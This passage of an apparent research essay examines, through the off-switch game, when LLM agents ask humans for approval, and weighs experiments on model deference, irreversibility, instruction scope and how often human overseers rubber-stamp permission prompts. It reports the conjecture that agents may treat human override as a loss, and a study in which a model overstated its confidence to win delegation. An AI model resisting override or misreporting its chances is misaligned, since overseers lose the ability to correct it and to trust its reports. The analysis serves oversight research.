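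In Anthropic's sample, only 11% of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches.

Claude Code asked more questions about harder tasks, as an agent that was more uncertain about them would. But Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the pattern could come from training that rewards asking, regardless of how uncertain the model is. Training can also reward deference directly. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that agents will tend to treat human override as a loss, but accepts that this holds only where such training fails to carry over to new situations.

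Pochampally's experiment comes closer to separating these explanations. Pochampally gave ten models 156 short scenarios, many in pairs designed to differ in a single feature. Models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were higher. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, because irreversibility and higher stakes raise the expected harm H. However, 13 of the 24 pairs for these two features also changed something else, which weakens the evidence.

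Whether the user had requested the action had the largest effect. When the instruction no longer covered the action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the share of human annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Pochampally concludes that the models treated the scope of the instruction as a strict limit, whereas the annotators used judgement. The models' behaviour looks more like following a rule than weighing benefits against harms.

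In the same study, the measured preference depended heavily on the method. Switching between equivalent ways of asking the same question changed how often one model chose to act by as much as 52.5 percentage points. All ten models also asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but ended only 4.2% of its tool-using runs with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a researcher who relied only on the judgements would have greatly overestimated how often this model asks when it uses tools.

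Models did much better with written rules, and three of them applied explicit policies about when to ask with 97% to 100% accuracy. A designer who wants an agent to ask can therefore make much progress by telling it when to, but its questions will then be evidence that it follows the policy, not that it values the answers.

Uncertainty doesn't reliably lead to asking, either. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that a model can recognise that it is uncertain and still choose the wrong next step, such as asking when it already has enough information to act.

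### Do people err as the noisy policy predicts?

The value of waiting also depends on the person who answers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Neither figure measures how well people judge, because a careful person and a careless one can approve the same share of requests, as the folder example showed.

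Measuring how accurately people judge requests requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The noisy approval policy can't produce these results. Under that policy, even a human choosing almost at random has a less than 50% chance of approving a harmful action, but the testers approved 86% of them. The policy is also symmetrical, so someone who approved 86% of harmful actions would refuse 86% of equally beneficial ones, while real users refuse 3% of all requests. Agrawal and colleagues' boundary, |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), relies on this symmetry, so it doesn't apply to overseers like these.

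Adding a bias towards approval could correct the average approval rate, but a policy that depends only on U would still give the same answer to the same request every time. These testers became less careful over a session as they saw more prompts. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners likewise described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

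We can put these rates into the folder example, using the 3% as a rough figure for needless refusals. If the human catches 13.6% of harmful deletions, waiting is worth

0.97 × 9 − 0.864 × 5 = 4.41

Acting is worth 4, so Δ is 0.41. If the human catches only 5%, waiting is worth 3.98 and Δ is −0.02. An agent that understood this would ask for approval at the start of a long session and stop asking later, even if its opinion of the files hadn't changed. Even at the start, waiting is worth only slightly more than acting, because the human approves almost everything.

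The exact figures deserve some caution. Anthropic published them to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also knew they were in a study and were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. But over-approval was also frequent in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where participants in the two groups not mentioned earlier approved 46% and 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them as prompts.

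For many Claude Code users, a program now makes the first decision about whether to approve an action, so the approval policy π(U) largely describes that program. The off-switch definition still works because it requires only the probability of approval for each U, but a positive Δ then measures deference to a program rather than a person.

### Reading preferences from choices

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing utilities by fitting them to models' choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes. These utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, but, as the paper's title indicates, the preferences did not become incentives. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) used trade-off scenarios and found meaningful coherence in only 8.3% of 48 combinations of model and category, and no detectable preference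 structure in 54.2%.

Choices should be better evidence of a model's preferences when they have consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models perform the tasks they chose and found that their preferences were similar. But we can't infer what a model would expect to gain from a human's veto just because it prefers explaining concepts to some other task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises treating such results as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

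As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that puts language models into the off-switch game itself, or that varies their uncertainty about U while holding their instructions fixed. Several studies come close:

- *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models accept or decline contracts. Their decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported. This resembles choosing between acting and switching off, without the option to wait.
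- *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tells a model its chance of answering a question correctly now and after looking something up, and discounts delayed answers. If the chances are 60% and 80% and a delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, looking it up is worth 0.72 and answering now is worth 0.60. This tests the value of information, but nobody can veto the answer.
- *The Confidence Game* (2026) told a model its true chance of success and let it choose how confident to appear to a user who might delegate a task to it. Where the user was certain to delegate after a confident report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. In the off-switch game, a mistake of that size about the human could easily change the sign of Δ.
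- *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a solver to calculate how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so researchers can tell whether a question was worth asking without relying on the model's own estimate.

The folder example would make a simple test. Researchers could tell a model the payoffs and probabilities, then describe either the human who is always right or the one who approves 90% of requests regardless. Both approve equally often, but Δ is 5 with the first and −0.4 with the second. A model that asked only the first would be responding to the value of the answer, while one that asked both would probably be following a rule. Researchers could also vary the probabilities to find the point at which each model stops asking, then compare it with the theory. The test would show how a model uses numbers it is given, but not what estimates of U and of the human it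 forms in ordinary work.
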